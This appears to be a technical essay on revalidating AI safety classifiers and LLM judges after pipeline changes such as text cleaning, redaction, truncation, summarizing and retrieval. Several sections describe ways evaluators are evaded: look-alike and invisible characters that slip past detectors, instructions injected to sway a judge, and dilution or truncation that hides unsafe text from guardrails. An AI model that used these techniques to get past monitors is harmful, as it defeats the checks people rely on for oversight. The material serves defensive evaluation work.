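# When to Revalidate AI Classifiers and LLM Judges After a Pipeline Change

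## What a validation of an evaluator establishes

AI developers use automated evaluators to label model outputs as harmful or harmless, correct or wrong, because people cannot read them all. Before relying on an evaluator, a careful developer validates it by having people and the evaluator label the same sample and counting the disagreements. Suppose a company does this in spring for an evaluator that measures how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. In summer, an engineer adds a cleaning step that strips web links and names from each answer before the evaluator receives it. In autumn, the reported harm rate drops from 10% to below 8%, although nobody has retrained the chatbot or changed the evaluator's model. The chatbot still gives harmful answers as often as before, but the evaluator misses more of them because part of the evidence was in the links.

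### Classifiers and LLM judges

Evaluators come in two main designs, trained classifiers and LLM judges. A trained classifier is a model whose weights (learned numerical parameters) were fitted to labelled examples. It returns a category, or a number that a threshold converts into one. An LLM judge is a language model that is given an instruction and a text and returns a verdict or a score. Many safety evaluators combine the two designs. LLaMA Guard and WildGuard, for example, are language models further trained to recognise harmful content.

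*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) describes where safety judges are used: in offline benchmarks, which count a model's bad answers to a fixed set of prompts; in automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave; and as guardrails, which flag or block unsafe inputs or outputs in deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the safety report that a company publishes with a model), covers several of these uses. OpenAI counted factual errors with a grading model that had web access, scored answers to jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's refusals) by whether they would help someone do harm, and described classifiers in the live product as a further safeguard. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) adds that LLM judges also label data and supply preferences for training other models. When a judge's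 preferences are used to train another model, its mistakes can affect that model's behaviour.

### One item through the pipeline

The evaluator's model is one link in a longer chain, the pipeline, which runs from the raw text x to the recorded verdict:

**verdict = parse(model(template(clean(x))))**

For example, a chatbot's reply might contain a fake message from a bank, with a link to a page where the customer should enter a password. The cleaning step replaces the link with a placeholder and removes the formatting. The template places the result under an instruction to decide whether the text helps someone commit fraud, and to begin the answer with YES or NO. The finished string, called the rendered input, is all the model receives. The model returns YES and a sentence of explanation. The parser reads the first word and records "harmful". A classifier would instead return a number such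 as 0.83, and the last step would compare it with a threshold such as 0.5.

Any of the outer steps can reverse this verdict even if the model's weights don't change. If the cleaning step deletes the whole sentence around a link, the model receives a polite note from a bank and returns NO. It also returns NO if the template cuts long texts at a fixed length and the fake message comes last. If someone rewords the instruction and the model begins its reply with its reasoning, the parser doesn't find YES or NO at the start and may record the reply as harmless by default.

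*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault of this kind in a real pipeline. Its judges decided whether individual steps by AI agents (models that act through software tools) were mistakes. The program that turned the agents' records into text kept the messages but dropped every tool call, the structured command through which an agent acts. Many steps consist only of a tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank. Two separately written checking programs passed the files. The files also matched their recorded hashes, fingerprints that reveal later changes to a file, because the text was already missing when the program computed them. After the researchers restored the calls, one judge flagged 20 of 30 faulty steps, up from 2.

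It was hard to tell from the verdicts that anything was wrong. That judge had declined to judge the blank faulty steps, and the pipeline counted this as "no error flagged". Four other judge configurations flagged between 7 and 20 of the 26 blank faulty steps, and between 7 and 22 of the 27 blank correct ones. Xia and colleagues chose the pipeline after finding the omission, so the case can't indicate how common such faults are, but it does show that verdicts can look ordinary when a link in the pipeline is broken.

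A developer therefore validates the whole chain in one configuration, meaning the exact version of every step at a given time, on one kind of input. Chehbouni and colleagues point out a similar principle in measurement theory, where validity belongs to the interpretation of scores in a particular context and is not a permanent property of a test. They say researchers often assume the opposite and use a judge validated in earlier studies on new tasks without checking it again.

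### Error rates and the corrected estimate

Validating a yes-or-no evaluator measures its true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good items it wrongly flags. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of bad items it misses, is 1 − TPR. If people have labelled 100 answers as harmful and 100 as harmless, and the evaluator flags 90 of the harmful answers and 5 of the harmless ones, then TPR is 0.90, FNR is 0.10 and FPR is 0.05.

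These rates determine what the evaluator will report. If p is the true share of harmful items, then

**flagged share = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)**

If p is 10%, 1,000 outputs contain 100 harmful ones and 900 harmless ones. The evaluator flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 45 of the harmless ones, for a total of 135, or 13.5%. The raw share is therefore too high here. With these error rates, it is correct only when a third of the outputs are harmful, because the missed harmful outputs then equal the wrongly flagged harmless ones in number. Above a third, it is too low.

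The distortion can be large for evaluators in use. Eiras and colleagues ran four open safety judges on 100 model responses, half of which were labeled unsafe by a majority of three human annotators. The last two columns below are calculated from the judges' error rates.

| Judge | FNR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Share flagged if 10% is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 28.6% |
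| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 14.0% |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 20.4% |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 20.6% |

ShieldGemma comes closest to the true rate of 10%, even though it misses half of the harmful responses, because its misses happen to offset many of its false alarms. Each rate in the table is based on only 50 responses, so even the validated figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for HarmBench's FNR of 0.12 runs from about 0.06 to 0.24.

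Solving the equation for p gives a corrected estimate:

**p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)**

In the example this is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%, the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it again for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for reporting judge results and adds a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the error rates and the flagged share. In that paper the judge marks answers as correct, so a "positive" is a good answer.

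The correction assumes that the error rates are still current. Suppose that by autumn in the opening case, the new cleaning step has lowered the TPR from 0.90 to 0.70 and left the FPR at 0.05. The evaluator now flags 0.70 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 11.5% of items. If the company corrects this figure with its spring rates, it gets (0.115 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 7.6%. With the current rates, it would get (0.115 − 0.05) / 0.65, or the true 10%. Nothing in the formula's output shows that the spring rates are out of date.

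Lee and colleagues assume that, for an item with a given true label, the probability of each verdict is the same in the labelled sample as in the data under test. They justify this by the common practice of using the same judge and prompting for both. The share of bad items may differ between the two. In a simulation, they held the true accuracy of the test data at 50% and varied that of the labelled sample from 25% to 75%, and the corrected estimate stayed unbiased. So a validation goes out of date when the error rates change, but not because of a change in the harm rate alone.

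A judge's error rates can change even when the judge and prompt stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. TPR − FPR was 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The correction made the estimate worse because it divides by TPR − FPR, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mismatch in the rates about elevenfold. Biology was a bad case, and the judge did better in mathematics, but the shared correction still showed a clear gap there between models whose true accuracies were almost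 equal.

Small changes in the FPR matter even more when the harm is rare. OpenAI estimated in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, which leaves a harm rate of about 0.047%. An evaluator with the error rates of the worked example would flag about 5% of these outputs, and more than 99% of its flags would be false alarms. If its FPR then rose from 0.050 to 0.051, the corrected estimate would rise by about 0.12 percentage points, two and a half times the harm rate. A validation on a few hundred labelled items could not detect a change in the FPR that small.

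### Inputs, responses and labels

A change to a pipeline or its surroundings can alter the inputs, the evaluator's response to the same input, or the meaning of the label. Each of these makes the old error rates wrong in a different way and requires different new evidence.

Distribution shift most often means that an evaluator now receives different inputs from those on which its developer validated it. Users may start to ask about other subjects, or a new version of the chatbot may write in another style. A change in style can matter even when the content stays the same. When Eiras and colleagues had another model retell unsafe responses as stories, HarmBench's judge missed 36% of them instead of 12%. A new cleaning step also changes the inputs, because the evaluator's model receives only the rendered text, which differs even though the raw text is the same. The old human labels may still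 be right, but the old verdicts no longer show how the evaluator performs on its current inputs.

The evaluator's response changes when an identical rendered input leads to a different verdict or score. The obvious cause is replacing the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) swapped only the judge's weights, keeping prompts, threshold and items fixed, and scores and rankings still changed. The model can also change without the developer seeing it. A service that resells access may route one model name to several providers, who compress the weights to different degrees, so fixing only the version does not fix the evaluator itself (*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, 2026).

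Such a change may well be an improvement and still alter a published score. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the company lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 74.72% to 74.01%. A better cheating-detection pipeline had caught nine illegitimate solutions that the original one had missed. Anthropic marked those nine as incorrect without rerunning the test, and the model itself had not changed.

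A developer cannot tell from a dashboard alone whether the inputs changed or the judge's response to them did. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge scores repeatedly. A worse product cannot affect those items, so if their scores move beyond chance, the judge has changed. "The judge" here includes every pipeline step the items pass through. Items stored as raw text go through the cleaning step each time and will register a change there, while items stored as rendered inputs skip that step and test only the model and the parser.

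The meaning of the label changes when people change what counts as good or bad. OpenAI holds its models to stricter standards for users it believes to be under 18, on subjects including sexual content and eating disorders, so the same answer can be acceptable for an adult and a violation for a teenager. An evaluator validated against the adult policy would still apply that policy to teenagers' conversations, and some of its verdicts would be wrong under the stricter one. Scoring the old labelled items again would not reveal these errors, because the human labels also follow the old policy, so people must relabel the items. In practice these changes often happen together. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets all evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores from older system cards directly with the newest ones.

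### Flips and the repeat baseline

Error rates are averages, so two configurations with similar error rates can still disagree on many individual items. A flip is a difference between two configurations' verdicts on the same item, and the flip rate is the share of items that flip. A negative flip goes from a correct verdict to a wrong one, and a positive flip goes from wrong to correct. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the number of items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, divided by the total number of items. Counting flips requires only the two sets of verdicts, but telling negative flips from positive ones also requires trusted labels.

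Suppose an old configuration judges 900 of 1,000 items correctly and a new one judges 920 correctly. The gain of 20 could come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 70 positive and 50 negative flips, in which case 12% of all verdicts have changed. If those 50 negative flips are all harmful answers that the evaluator used to catch, a guardrail now misses them even though its accuracy has risen. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers in general, and adds that negative flips can occur on items the old model classified confidently as well as on borderline ones.

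Some verdicts would flip without any pipeline change, because many LLM judges do not always give the same verdict on the same input. The repeat baseline is how often an evaluator returns the same verdict when given an identical input twice. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for their task. At temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, the figure was still 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan had picked answers of similar quality, which made the choices hard. The main experiment also randomized the order of the two answers, so part of the 13.6% reflects a preference for whichever answer came first. A judge should be more consistent when the cases are clear-cut and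 the input is fixed.

This figure, which Yagubyan calls a "flip rate", measures how often a single run disagrees with the majority verdict of 50 runs. Two single runs disagree with each other more often. If 14% of runs on an item give the minority verdict, two runs differ with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%. A developer who ran a set of such items once before a change and once after it would find about a quarter of the verdicts flipped even if the change had no effect.

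## Cleaning, redacting and cutting text before it is judged

In the opening case, a cleaning step lowered the evaluator's TPR by removing links the evaluator needed. Developers clean, redact or cut text for good reasons, such as protecting customers' privacy or fitting a long text within a model's input limit, but each of these steps deletes or rewrites part of the text.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence that can disappear |
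|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalization | Text with look-alike letters, invisible characters or typographic variants | The same words in plain characters | Signs that someone disguised the text; accents and symbols that carry meaning |
| Markup and whitespace stripping | Text with headings, bold type, block quotes and indentation | Plain text in a single run | The line between a quotation and the writer's own words; the structure of code and tables |
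| Redaction of personal data | Names, addresses, links, account numbers | Placeholders such as [NAME] | Whether a link is fake; who did what to whom |
| Removal of suspected injected instructions | Text with sentences that seem to address the judge | The text without those sentences | The instruction itself, when writing it was the violation |
| Truncation | A long text or record | Its beginning, its end or a few selected fields | Everything outside the cut |
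| Summarizing | A long text | A short paraphrase by another model | Exact wording, level of detail, qualifications |

Deleting text that showed an item was bad raises the FNR because the evaluator now misses the item, while deleting text that showed an item was harmless raises the FPR. For example, if a writer puts an insult in a block quote to complain about it and cleaning removes the quote marks, the insult looks like the writer's own.

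Much of the controlled evidence on cleaning comes from AI-text detectors, which classify a text as machine-written (a "positive") or human-written. Many detectors rely on surface patterns such as word choice and how predictable each word is, so they probably react more strongly to small character changes than an LLM judge does when deciding whether an answer is harmful.

### Unicode normalization

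Unicode assigns each character a number, and two characters that look identical can have different numbers. A language model splits text into tokens according to these numbers, so a familiar word with one look-alike letter can reach the model as a string of rare fragments, even though a human reader sees no difference.

A changelog entry that reads "added Unicode normalization" could describe several different operations, including standard NFKC normalization and the use of a lookup table to replace look-alike letters. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) put look-alike letters into machine-written texts, and 41% of the texts then got past a detector. NFKC converts variants such as full-width letters into plain ones, but it left that figure at 41% because it doesn't convert letters from other alphabets into Latin ones. A lookup table of look-alikes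 cut the figure to 2%.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of machine-written text on altered human and machine texts. Earlier tests had mostly altered only the machine texts. Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts as machine-written. When they inserted invisible characters into the human texts, one detector flagged 98% of them.

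Shill and Nandi reversed most of this damage with simple cleaning. They removed the invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters using a 47-entry table, and applied NFKC normalization. That detector's FPR fell back to 1%, and all nine detectors caught as many machine-written texts as they had before the invisible characters were added. On texts with look-alike letters, detection returned to 86% to 104% of its original level.

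A longer table did worse on unaltered human text. Unicode publishes a full list of confusable characters, 1,861 of which map to plain Latin letters and other basic characters. On DetectRL, one of the study's two text collections, the full list reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short table reversed 61.8%. On the other collection, RAID, both reversed more than 99%, but the full list raised false accusations on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, and the short table did so for none. The full list had rewritten 15.3% of the unaltered documents, against 2.8% for the short table, and some of the changes were wrong, such as turning a look-alike capital I into a lowercase l.

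Shill and Nandi also conclude that the full list fails to restore detection, but their figures for individual detectors are less clear-cut. With the full list, detection of texts with look-alikes returned to between 80% and 105% of its original level. This was lower than with the short table for four detectors and equal or slightly higher for the other five. The evidence for an increase in false accusations is stronger. A developer who chose a table by the share of disguised characters it reverses would pick the full list and get a higher FPR with some detectors.

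Normalization also removes evidence that someone disguised the text, which an evaluator needs if it looks for attempts to evade a filter. Shill and Nandi mention a detector that keeps this evidence by passing the difference between the raw and normalized text to its classifier.

### Cleaning at training time and at run time

A developer may clean text at three different times: when training a classifier, when validating it and when using it. If f is the classifier and c is the cleaning step, the validation measures

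**TPR in validation = P(f(c_val(x)) = flagged | x is bad)**

while the users of the evaluator depend on

**TPR at run time = P(f(c_run(x)) = flagged | x is bad)**

If c_val and c_run differ, the validated figure describes a different pipeline from the one in use. This can happen by accident, for example when a team takes its validation items from a database that stores cleaned text while the live service receives raw text.

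Cleaning at training time may differ from cleaning at run time without making the validation wrong, but it determines which kinds of text the classifier learns to handle. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of training-time and run-time cleaning for an AI-text detector. They trained it on raw or normalized text and ran it on raw or normalized text. They tested each combination with and without an extra component that measured features such as readability, which made eight configurations. The table gives the TPR on RAID's hidden test of 672,000 texts, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

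| Training text | Run-time text | TPR without extra component | TPR with extra component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 94.72% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 87.45% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 93.64% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 75.59% |

Normalizing text at run time raised the TPR in every comparison, by 1.08 to 15.04 percentage points, while normalizing the training text lowered it in every comparison, by 2.05 to 18.05 points. The TPR fell because RAID contains many disguised copies of the same articles. Normalization turned some of these copies back into the originals, and deduplication then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, this left 1,223 distinct ones, a loss of 35.4%. The classifier was therefore not trained on these disguises, and it failed on uncleaned text that contained them at run time.

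The best configuration treated training text and run-time text differently, so the two do not always need to match. However, validation text must be cleaned the same way as run-time text.

Almost all of the difference came from two of RAID's twelve categories of text, those with look-alike letters and those with invisible characters. When given raw text, the detector trained on normalized text caught 11.05% of the texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with invisible characters. The best configuration caught 96.98% of both. Mady and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and three runs of one configuration that differed only in random seed spanned 10.68 points on this measure, so the smaller gaps in the table could be chance. The drops of 12 and 15 points from removing run-time normalization are larger than that spread and appear both with and without the extra component.

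Validation on ordinary text would have missed this failure. Mady and colleagues also tested the detectors on HC3 Plus and MAGE, two collections without disguised characters. The detector trained on normalized text had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on human and on machine texts) of 93.35% with run-time normalization and 93.55% without it. Removing run-time normalization therefore slightly improved accuracy on these collections, even though it lowered the detector's score by 15 points on RAID. The validation set has to include the kind of text that normalization is meant to handle.

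### Markup and whitespace

Stripping markup from a text can change a pipeline's output even when the words stay the same, because the pipeline may use the markup before deleting it. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found an extreme case among Russian-language texts. The pipeline treated lines in bold as headings, separated them from the prose, counted the bold fragments and then removed all markup. When Kirichenko deleted the emphasis markers from one source document, the pipeline still produced the same full text of 14,485 characters. However, it now counted lines that had been headings as prose, which grew from 5,540 to 5,792 characters, and the count of bold fragments fell from 76 to zero.

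The classifier received these counts and measurements of the prose as its input. Before the change, six versions of the classifier, trained on different parts of the data, gave the document a probability of 0.97 to 1.00 of being machine-written. Afterwards they gave it 0.03 to 0.23, so all six verdicts flipped. Comparing the two full texts would have shown no difference, because only the features that the pipeline calculated from them had changed.

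This is one document in a study by one independent researcher, and it is not typical even of that study. Kirichenko made the same change to 60 documents, and it left the pipeline's output unchanged for 32 of them. Across all 60, it flipped an average of 2.3% of the classifier's decisions. An LLM judge scored the prose from 0 to 100, and its score changed by more than five points for two of the 60.

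When Shill and Nandi added extra spaces between words, the share of machine-written texts that one trained classifier caught fell from 23% to almost zero. Collapsing repeated spaces brought it back to 90% of its original level and the other eight detectors to 99% or 100% of theirs. But the same step would damage other kinds of input, such as Python code, where indentation determines what a program does. A judge that receives code with collapsed spaces may mark a correct answer as wrong.

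### Redaction of personal data

A redaction tool replaces personal data with placeholders. How much this harms an evaluator depends on what it measures. A politeness judge rarely needs an account number, but a factual accuracy judge can't detect that an answer names the wrong person if the name has become [NAME]. An evaluator that checks whether a chatbot reveals personal data will miss every leak that an earlier step has redacted.

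The form of the placeholder matters too. If every person becomes [NAME], a judge can't tell who threatened whom. The redaction program bc2, which many California prosecutors use to hide race from the person who decides on charges, therefore gives each person a label such as [Victim 3] and uses it in every document in the case. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2 by having an LLM judge search redacted police reports for names and other details that the program had missed. They also wanted to test a program that replaces real names with invented ones, but first had to change the invented names into placeholders, because the judge would otherwise have wrongly counted them as missed names.

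Redaction tools also differ in what they remove, and a good result on one kind of text may not hold on another. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four designs on a sample task that turned résumés into profiles. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the personal data and missed every name it had not been given in advance. Microsoft's Presidio caught all the personal data. But when Walia and colleagues ran Presidio on police reports, it left at least one name in 71.3% of them.

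The two figures measure different things, because a report counts as a failure if even one name is missed. A tool that catches 99% of names would still miss at least one in about 63% of reports with 100 names each. Even so, a perfect score on résumés was a poor guide to performance on police reports.

People don't fully agree on what a tool should remove, either. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to judge possible redactions, who agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the mandatory redactions but only 47.7% of those that depend on context. Two reasonable tools can therefore delete different evidence from the same text, so replacing one with the other can change the evaluator's rendered input.

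There is little direct evidence on how redaction affects LLM judges. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model answered users' prompts with and without redaction, and a judge chose the better answer. On two sets of 50 prompts, the judge preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt 78% and 80% of the time, so redaction had removed information that mattered for a good answer. *Redakto* (2026), which presents another redaction tool, reports that in most cases its redacted texts stayed about as useful as the originals. Neither result gives a judge's error rates on the same items before and after redaction, which a developer needs to know. *Redacting Personal Data* leaves the effect of placeholders on a language model's output to future work.

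### Redactions that were already there

Sometimes text has already been cleaned before it enters the pipeline. Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 US states through public records requests. Many agencies had covered names with black boxes before releasing them.

These old redactions caused two problems. bc2 starts by reading the text from an image of each page, and the boxes often prevented it from recognizing a continuous line of text, which led to further errors in later steps. The boxes also covered names that bc2 should have had to find. A report with no visible names counts as a success whether or not bc2 works. Suppose bc2 leaves a name in 10% of intact reports. If an agency has already covered every name in 200 of 1,000 reports, bc2 will fail on 80 of the other 800, so its measured failure rate across all 1,000 will be 8%.

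Walia and colleagues used a language model to find pages with old redactions and excluded the affected reports from this part of the test. In a small hand-checked sample, the model found 92.5% of the affected reports, but about a third of the reports it marked had no old redactions. They don't say how much the old redactions would have improved bc2's measured results.

The same problem can arise when a company validates an evaluator on stored conversations from which a privacy filter has removed names and links, but runs the live evaluator on conversations that haven't been filtered. The live error rates can be higher or lower than the validated ones, because names and links can help the evaluator recognize harmful items but can also make harmless ones look suspicious.

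### Suspected injected instructions

Some texts contain sentences meant to influence the judge, such as by telling it which verdict to give. A filter can delete sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases before the judge receives the text. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) tested such a filter on 566 synthetic items and found that it left accuracy on ordinary items unchanged. The filter cut the success of the attacks used to build it by 72%, but cut the success of attacks with new wordings by only 27%.

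This kind of filter puts items that contain or quote attempts to manipulate an AI system most at risk. If the evaluator's task is to detect such attempts, the deleted sentence is the violation and the rest of the text may look harmless, so the filter raises the FNR. The filter can also remove sentences from a security lesson or a news report that quotes an attempt, and the judge may then mark the damaged text as incoherent or incomplete. An average over ordinary items would hide both effects, so a validation needs items whose correct label depends on the suspicious sentence.

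### Truncation

Models accept a limited amount of text, and long inputs cost more, so many pipelines keep only the beginning or the end. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a guardrail, points out that cutting the start removes earlier context, cutting the end removes the newest content, and an attacker can exploit either gap. Truncation can also cause a false alarm when a chatbot repeats a dangerous request before refusing it and the cut removes the refusal.

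Shortening texts can make one evaluator flag fewer of them and another flag more. Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words and kept the detectors' thresholds fixed. Fast-DetectGPT's TPR fell from 0.72 to 0.32, while its FPR stayed at 0.01. RADAR's TPR rose from 0.24 to 0.74, but it now flagged 61% of human texts. A third detector, Binoculars, stayed stable.

Guardrails also miss more in long inputs, so keeping the whole text doesn't solve the problem. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrail configurations on short unsafe passages placed inside harmless text. When the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the true positive rate (TPR) fell by 50 percentage points on average. Most of this drop came from dilution, meaning that unsafe text made up a smaller share of the input. When repeats of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, the TPR fell by only 18 points.

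They then tested guardrails on only part of a long text. With the full text, six guardrails had an average TPR of 47.8%. It rose to 70.2% when they received only the unsafe passage and fell to 24.0% when they received the same amount of randomly chosen surrounding text. So whether a cut helps or hurts depends on whether it keeps the evidence, and a fixed rule such as "keep the first 4,000 tokens" applies regardless of where the evidence is.

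An alternative to truncation is to split the text into overlapping windows and judge each one. With the settings in *HaloGuard 1.0*, an input of 10,000 tokens requires about four model passes instead of one. This covers the text that truncation would remove, although a harmful request spread thinly over a long text may still look safe in each window. Judging several windows also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a pipeline flags a text whenever any window is flagged, and each of four windows has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, then the FPR for the whole text is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a developer can't assume that the FPR from single-pass validation still applies.

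Some pipelines keep selected fields instead of a continuous stretch of text. For an AI agent, a judge may receive only the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured the effect of this on a simulated customer-support desk. A program produced correct runs, copied them, and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged.

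An LLM judge that received only the request and reply could not distinguish faults of these four types from the matching correct runs, because it received identical text for both. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, and flagged the correct runs just as often. TPR − FPR was therefore zero for these faults, which makes the correction formula from the previous section unusable.

When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of these types and none of 100 correct runs. Part of the improvement came from the new instruction. When the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than correct ones, compared with 100 points when it was told to check each step. Even with the longer record, the judge missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies.

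The missing tool calls that Xia and colleagues found had a similar effect by accident. A developer can check for both problems by comparing the rendered inputs of items with different correct labels. If two such inputs are identical, no judge can tell them apart, whatever its model or prompt.

In Kirichenko's study, shortening 60 documents of ordinary prose by about a quarter changed an LLM judge's score by more than five points out of 100 on seven of them. The program that shortened the documents also removed most paragraph breaks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

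### Summaries and automatic omission

A summary lets a judge cover a conversation too long to read in full, but it adds a second language model to the pipeline, and that model's output determines which evidence the judge receives. The summarizer may reduce a chatbot's precise instructions for something dangerous to "discussed the topic", and the judge would then miss the harm. It may also turn a vague answer into "explained how to do it", which could lead the judge to flag harm that isn't there. It may leave out the wording that makes a remark abusive, or a qualification that makes a medical answer safe. When the provider updates the summarizer, the text the judge receives changes even though the judge's model and prompt have not.

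*Beyond Truncation* (2026) tested a more cautious operation, which removed only text that seemed to repeat something elsewhere in the same answer. On 2,010 model answers it removed less than 3% of the tokens, and the cuts looked safe on every automatic measure. But a close reading of 936 cuts found that 59.4% had lost content or damaged the form of the answer. In some cases the program had treated a property of one list item as a repetition because other items shared it.

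An LLM judge that had passed its control tests missed about nine in ten of the harmful cuts, because it rated the missing content as something a reader could recover from the rest of the answer. A revised cutting method looked much better on the answers that had guided the revision, where 5.0% of its cuts were harmful, but on new answers 10.2% were harmful.

These figures measure damage to the text, not changes in a judge's verdicts, and a judge can still reach the right verdict on a damaged text. But full summaries rewrite far more than 3% of a text, so a developer can't establish that a summary is safe by asking another model whether it kept everything important. A more direct test is to judge the same labelled items with and without summarizing and compare the errors.

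### Reasons to sanitize and what it costs

Developers often have to sanitize text even though doing so removes evidence. An LLM judge may run on another company's servers, and a customer who wrote to a bank may not have agreed to have their name and account number sent there. Redacting these details takes little computing time. In *Redacting Personal Data*, the fastest design that caught all personal data took about 13 milliseconds, or 0.15% of the time of the language-model call that followed. Security is another strong reason to sanitize text. In tests by Shill and Nandi and by Mady and colleagues, simple normalization undid most of the damage from disguised characters. Without it, some detectors would have been useless on such text.

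Sanitization can also make verdicts fairer or more accurate by removing cues that an evaluator should not use. In Kirichenko's data, the human and machine texts came from different sources. A classifier given only the source's name ranked machine texts above human ones perfectly in the median test. But at its normal threshold, it labelled every human text from an unfamiliar source as machine-written. An evaluator that relies on traces of the source, such as a website's menu text, could likewise pass validation and then fail on text from unfamiliar sources. Removing these traces forces the evaluator to use other cues.

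Redaction may remove such cues only in part. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a statistical model could rank cases within a county by whether the arrested person was non-White. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.82 with all the information in the reports, 0.70 without the details that California requires prosecutors' offices to redact, and 0.63 when the locations and further physical descriptions that bc2 removes were also left out. These are estimates from features that a language model extracted from the original reports, not tests on redacted text. Removing still more could leave prosecutors with a less accurate account of the case, which is why Walia and colleagues argue that a victim's words should often stay as they are, even when the dialect hints at someone's race.

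The same trade-off applies to an evaluator, and a developer can often reduce the loss without giving up the protection. For the fake bank message, the cleaning step could check the link before removing it and insert "[link to a site that does not belong to the bank]" instead of "[link]". The judge would then receive the relevant fact without the address. However, the check can also change or fail, so the validation has to cover it.

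Strict privacy rules also make later checks harder. The software that runs bc2 for prosecutors deletes all report data within four hours, which protects the people in the reports but prevents anyone from running last month's raw reports through a new version of the program. A company with a similar rule for its chatbot would need to set aside a small sample of raw conversations, with permission and restricted access, and record whether the human labels refer to the raw or the cleaned text.

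## Added context and changed style in the judged text

A company can change what its evaluator receives without deleting anything. It may connect its chatbot to a document search, let conversations run longer, rewrite the chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), or replace the chatbot's model. The first two changes add text around the question or answer that the evaluator judges, and the last two change how the answer is written. Any of these changes may make the error rates from the last validation wrong, even if the answers are as harmful as before.

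### Retrieved documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A guardrail may receive either the question alone or the augmented prompt, depending on where the developer placed it in the pipeline. The developer can switch between these inputs without changing the guardrail itself.

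*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how this switch affects verdicts. The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks and retrieved the five best-matching passages for each from English Wikipedia. Five guardrails judged every query with and without the passages. They were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers prompted to act as guardrails. To test verdicts on answers as well, the researchers had eight language models respond to the queries with the passages added. Each guardrail then judged every response twice, once alongside the original query and once alongside the query with the passages.

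Adding harmless encyclopedia passages flipped input verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, although such passages should not affect whether a request is harmful. The flip rate ranged from 3% for the steadiest guardrail to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of the flips were negative. Because every query was harmful, each negative flip was a new miss, and the average false negative rate (FNR) rose by 7.3 percentage points. About 90% of Llama Guard 4's flips were negative, which implies that its FNR rose by roughly 19 points.

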